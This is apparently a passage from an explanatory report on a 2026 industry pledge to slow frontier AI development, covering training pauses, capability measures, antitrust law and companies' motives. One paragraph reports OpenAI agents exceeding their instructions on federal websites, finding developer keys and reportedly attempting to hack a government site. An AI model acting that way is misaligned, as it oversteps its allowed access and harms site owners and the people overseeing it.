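Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The posts from Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything specific.

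The essay had opponents from the start. David Sacks argued that American restraint would let adversaries catch up, and Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Neither Congress nor the president required any developer to slow down that autumn, so the companies largely set their own pace.

### What the companies had done by December

| Promise in September | Position in early December |
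|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | METR staff have worked there since October |
| OpenAI will do the same | Four assessors have agreements, with narrower access than Altman's words suggested |
| OpenAI will not sell shares to the public in 2026 | No share sale so far |
| Developers will slow down | OpenAI paused training in late September, and Anthropic postponed one pretraining run |
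| Companies in democracies will set common limits | Proposals, but no agreement |
| Governments will coordinate globally | A US-China dialogue without a commitment to slow down |

Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing the share sale left OpenAI freer to accept delays that new shareholders might resent, but didn't require it to delay anything.

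OpenAI's September pause was again a response to specific incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others took free information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The evaluator Transluce said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the department's website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The agents don't seem to have obtained any non-public information. OpenAI stopped training anyway, hours after disclosing the incidents, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

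OpenAI had paused in July after a serious attack on another company, and in September it paused over incidents that did little or no damage. That is some evidence that it had become more cautious, but it may also have paused because the government was now one of the affected parties and the public was watching.

Anthropic took its most expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was inadequate.

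Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may also have moved the price.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, and it could use the same weeks and computers for the later stages of their training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's people inside the company could also check what happened to the computing power.

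The essay also announced a smaller measure. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If such a model arrived every 60 days and made research 20% faster than its predecessor did, the wait would reduce the average speed of research by about 4%. Amodei calls the rule experimental and a small first step.

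Another LessWrong reader explains why Anthropic might accept a delay but not stop. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, and it would fall to 60% if Anthropic quit. A delay that raised the 80% to 90% would be worthwhile as long as Anthropic's chance of being first stayed above one in three. The argument's weakness is its assumption that other developers are less careful, which every developer can believe of its rivals.

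### How to measure a slowdown

Companies that want to slow down together need a way to measure how capable their models are. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as one measure. Loss indicates how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8, or a loss of about 2.1, is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a loss of about 1.4.

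Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" and would not cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the wider case for limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. In their view, even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if people couldn't understand it. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew.

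This goes further than Amodei's argument for time to fix alignment, because it implies that some systems would be too capable even if alignment worked. But OpenAI also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and a company could accept "evolving limits" while expecting to raise each limit whenever it was ready to cross it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he considers loss a flawed basis for a limit, though an excellent research tool. He argues that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He adds that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers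 towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without changing its loss. Companies are also hard to compare, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and another company's code could be easier or harder to predict. Each company has an interest in choosing the measure that restrains its rivals most.

A limit on computing power has a similar problem, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for frontier models.

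### Could antitrust law block a joint slowdown?

Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit what they produce, courts usually find the deal illegal without considering its benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a prosecutor could describe that as a deal to limit production. Executives who break this law can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

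Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. An agreement to slow innovation can therefore be suspect even if it doesn't cover prices, although AI developers would be delaying a hazard rather than a safeguard.

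The law still allows companies to lobby together for rules that bind all of them. They can usually agree on technical safety standards too, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Each company can also slow down on its own, even if it expects others to follow, which may be why Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as something developers could adopt individually.

However, a public invitation to rivals carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, which sold newspaper advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war.

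Congress could remove most of the uncertainty with a narrow exemption that covers delays and safety tests but not prices. It could also order the slowdown itself. Either step would let public concern help developers that want to slow down but fear both their rivals and the courts. Consumer groups would have good reason to watch an exemption closely, since companies that meet to discuss delays could easily end up discussing other things, such as prices.

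### Did AI progress slow?

The releases that autumn show little sign of restraint. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

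METR also found rapid progress on longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of public models is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks.

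The companies' own data also suggest that development did not slow down. METR calculated from Pachocki's figures that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. It also found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and it attributes most of that increase to AI's help with the research. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than the others and was considerably more capable than Fable 5.2.

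None of these figures can show whether the pledge worked, mainly because developers prepare a leading model for months before releasing it. Google's run of releases began less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 appeared eight weeks after it, so the companies had probably done much of the work on all these models before 12 September. Anthropic's six-week delay can't affect any model until 2027.

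METR's study of Anthropic doesn't separate the periods either, since it began a month before the pledge and ended about six weeks after it.

Even a real slowdown would be hard to detect so soon. Suppose the best model had a time horizon of 20 hours in September. After three months, it would reach about 36 hours if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, and about 32 hours if the pledge had lengthened the doubling time to 4.5 months. METR's estimates for individual models usually have margins of error much wider than this four-hour difference.

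Progress was also speeding up before the pledge, so it could have kept accelerating even if the pledge slowed it considerably. For example, if AI's help would have doubled the speed of research and caution cut that speed by a fifth, research would still be 1.6 times as fast as before. Nobody knows what the pace would have been without the pledge, because no comparable group of developers went through the same autumn without making one.

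The pauses are better evidence, since they show what companies gave up. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, six weeks of progress increases the time horizon by about 30%. A LessWrong reader estimates that OpenAI lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic will lose to its delay. If so, the two companies slowed by similar amounts without an agreement, and neither gained much on the other. But Anthropic had a much stronger model by November. It may have delayed the next one because it concluded from that model that its precautions were inadequate, or because it could wait without falling behind.

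### Why the companies made the pledge

Sacks suspected a trick, and on the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry gets control of the rules that should restrain it.

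The election can explain some of the timing, but a company that only wanted to influence the vote would have had little reason to announce its most expensive step on 30 November, almost four weeks after the polls closed. One LessWrong reader points out that the six weeks end around when the new Congress arrives, so Anthropic may have had a different political audience in mind. Still, the company did roughly what Sacks had dared it to do, at least for one training run.

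Fear of a harsher law is a more plausible explanation. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders was already pushing to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thinks publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Altman, Musk and Hassabis may also have worried about being the only leader to refuse.

However, the law that Amodei requested in November would be expensive for Anthropic too. He wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without better safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. A company mainly trying to avoid strict rules would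 probably have asked for one weak federal law that overrode the states.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A joint slowdown would suit the leader, because each company would keep its place. Anthropic then raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, while OpenAI waited to go public.

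Amodei could reply that the race to the top works better with Anthropic in the lead, and that its delay gives rivals six weeks to catch up. A leader interested only in its position would not have slowed down until its rivals did. Mowshowitz is not satisfied by this sort of answer, because he thinks Anthropic's example leads other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers still far from adequate.

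Karpf also objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Bank supervisors are effective, he writes, because they are there by law and the bank can be punished, while evaluators whom a company invites may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The pay gap is a real danger, but the charge of self-regulation is unfair, since the September essay asked governments to require evaluators at other companies and the November essay asked for testing by government agencies or firms they license.

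Real alarm inside the companies probably explains a good deal. Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, before the Hugging Face attack and the September panic. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted the company meant it and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The attack gave Amodei a vivid example, and the pauses that summer showed companies would stop training, at least briefly, after a frightening incident.

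Public alarm therefore explains the pledge's timing and the number of rivals that joined it better than it explains the idea itself. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, during a political panic. Three competitors endorsed it the same day, although Anthropic's proposal in June had drawn no such response.
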